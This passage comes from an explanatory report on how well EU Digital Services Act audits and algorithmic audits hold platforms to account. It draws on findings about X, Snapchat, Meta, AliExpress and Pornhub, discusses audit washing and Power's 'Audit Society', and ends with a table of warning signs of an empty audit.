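X had a tougher auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform managed risks to society, even though the Commission was investigating X at the time. For instance, X had a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy purely as a safeguard and hadn't considered that leaving the posts up might also create risks.

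X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on managing these risks, arguing in part that the Commission might eventually disagree with them. For the second audit it hired another firm, BDO. Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and other EU audit laws require it, but where FTI had published a criticism, BDO gave no verdict on the duties under investigation.

FTI was strict, but it wasn't right about everything. Zornetta notes that FTI found that X had complied with its duty to give outside researchers access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it had not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including that one.

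Snapchat may have responded better. In its first audit, the auditor found that the company had only partly met three duties. A year later, the same auditor gave it an overall opinion of "positive with comments", according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. This suggests that Snapchat corrected the faults, although the auditor may have judged them differently the second time.

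In the second round, 19 overall opinions were negative, one was positive with comments and one was fully positive, according to Compact, a magazine published by KPMG, which is one of the auditors. These results sound worse than they are, because a single failed duty can make the overall opinion negative.

#### Whether regulators used the audits

Scott (2025) says in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national authorities searched the first year's audits and risk assessments for the most common risks, so regulators at least read the audits. It is much less clear whether the audits led to any penalties. Albert couldn't tell whether the Commission was using FTI's criticisms in its investigation of X's risk management, which was still open when X was fined.

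In some cases the European Commission has got results on matters where the auditor gave no verdict. Meta agreed to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. EY's audit had skipped several of Facebook's duties on these subjects. The Commission also fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, had given no verdict on its management of risks like these.

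#### The third round

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the 2026 reports on 1 December, while they were still coming out. The auditor FTI had found and disclosed that Pornhub was non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but the company had not corrected the fault. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument.

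Other platforms did change their risk assessments. Most now compare their protections for children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The change followed official guidelines on what the regulator expected of every platform, so little of it can be credited to the audits. The reports also describe what companies say they do, and Scott and Jahangir warn that this doesn't establish whether users are safe.

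Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared the first two rounds of risk reports, with similarly discouraging results. It found that platforms had settled into a compliance routine for dealing with threats to elections and public debate, with little sign of learning. The audits examined those risk reports, so one would expect at least some improvement if platforms had taken the auditors' comments seriously.

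### Audit washing and the appeal of paperwork

Audits that change little can still benefit the companies that pay for them. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, call this audit washing, by analogy with "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. They argue that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance about a harmful or even illegal system. An applicant rejected by the résumé tool might then be worse off than if nobody had audited it, because the vendor could answer her complaint with a certificate.

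Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing AI can be actively harmful. They think industry-led audits and standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often can't check an organisation's work directly, so they check its systems for controlling that work. Organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can check. This can have two results, neither of which requires anyone to be dishonest. Sometimes a separate office handles the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. In other cases the audit changes the work itself, because staff concentrate on what the auditors measure and neglect things that may matter more.

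The DSA audits fit this description well. Platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment. The auditors didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one. A platform could follow this advice fully by writing a policy and training its staff, and still launch a dangerous feature.

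Measuring the product directly doesn't entirely solve the problem. If the résumé vendor knows that its auditor will calculate impact ratios by sex and race, its engineers have little reason to look for discrimination against disabled people. The face-analysis companies may also have focused on what their audits measured.

But Power's argument doesn't make paperwork worthless. LinkedIn's auditor couldn't check its figures precisely because the company had too little of it.

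### Can publicity replace a penalty?

Supporters of public audits reply that a company may correct a fault simply because it doesn't want to look worse than its rivals. *Gender Shades* is good evidence for this, since the researchers couldn't fine anyone. They named several companies, ran the same test on their products and published the results together. Each company then had to worry that a competitor would fix its product first. Repeating the test later also let the public see which companies had improved.

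Publicity seems to work best when customers can compare products and switch between them. A business choosing face-analysis software could compare the error rates and buy from Microsoft. Pornhub's adult visitors are unlikely to leave just because an auditor thinks the site should check their age, and a job applicant can't choose which screening tool an employer uses.

The DSA audits are public and annual, but hard to compare. Zornetta points out that they cover different periods and use different methods, and most auditors ran few independent tests. A platform with nine failures may be less compliant than one with none, or it may just have had a stricter auditor. Ratings become useful to customers and journalists only when auditors measure the same thing in the same way, as *Gender Shades* did.

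Comparable scores aren't always enough either. Some AI developers disclosed less in 2025 even though the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them publicly, and New York City's employers had reason to withhold unfavourable audits. Publicity therefore needs at least a rule requiring companies to publish their results, good or bad. Even then, publicity is unlikely to influence a company that has little to lose from a bad result.

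### Signs of an empty audit

A reader who has only the published report can still look for four warning signs.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company chose the scope | Whether the report says who picked the products, versions and tests, and what they left out | A small first audit, if the report says plainly how little it covers |
| No named owner | Whether each finding identifies the company and post that must correct it | The public version omits names, but the regulator's or customer's copy has them |
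| No re-test | Whether the report gives a date for a re-test, and whether the next report contains the result | The correction isn't due yet |
| No negative findings | How many criteria the auditor tested, how hard they were to meet, and how often the same auditor has failed anyone | The company complied, as Wikipedia's auditor found in 2024 |

One of these signs proves little on its own, but several together are a reason to doubt the audit, especially if the company quotes it in advertising. It also helps to compare the report with the previous year's, if there is one. If a finding has disappeared, the company may have corrected the fault or narrowed the audit's scope, or a new auditor may not have looked for it.

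The re-test is probably the most useful sign to check first. A company can agree to a broad scope, name a responsible manager and publish a long list of failures without correcting any of them, but it is much harder to pass an independent re-test for the same fault without fixing it.
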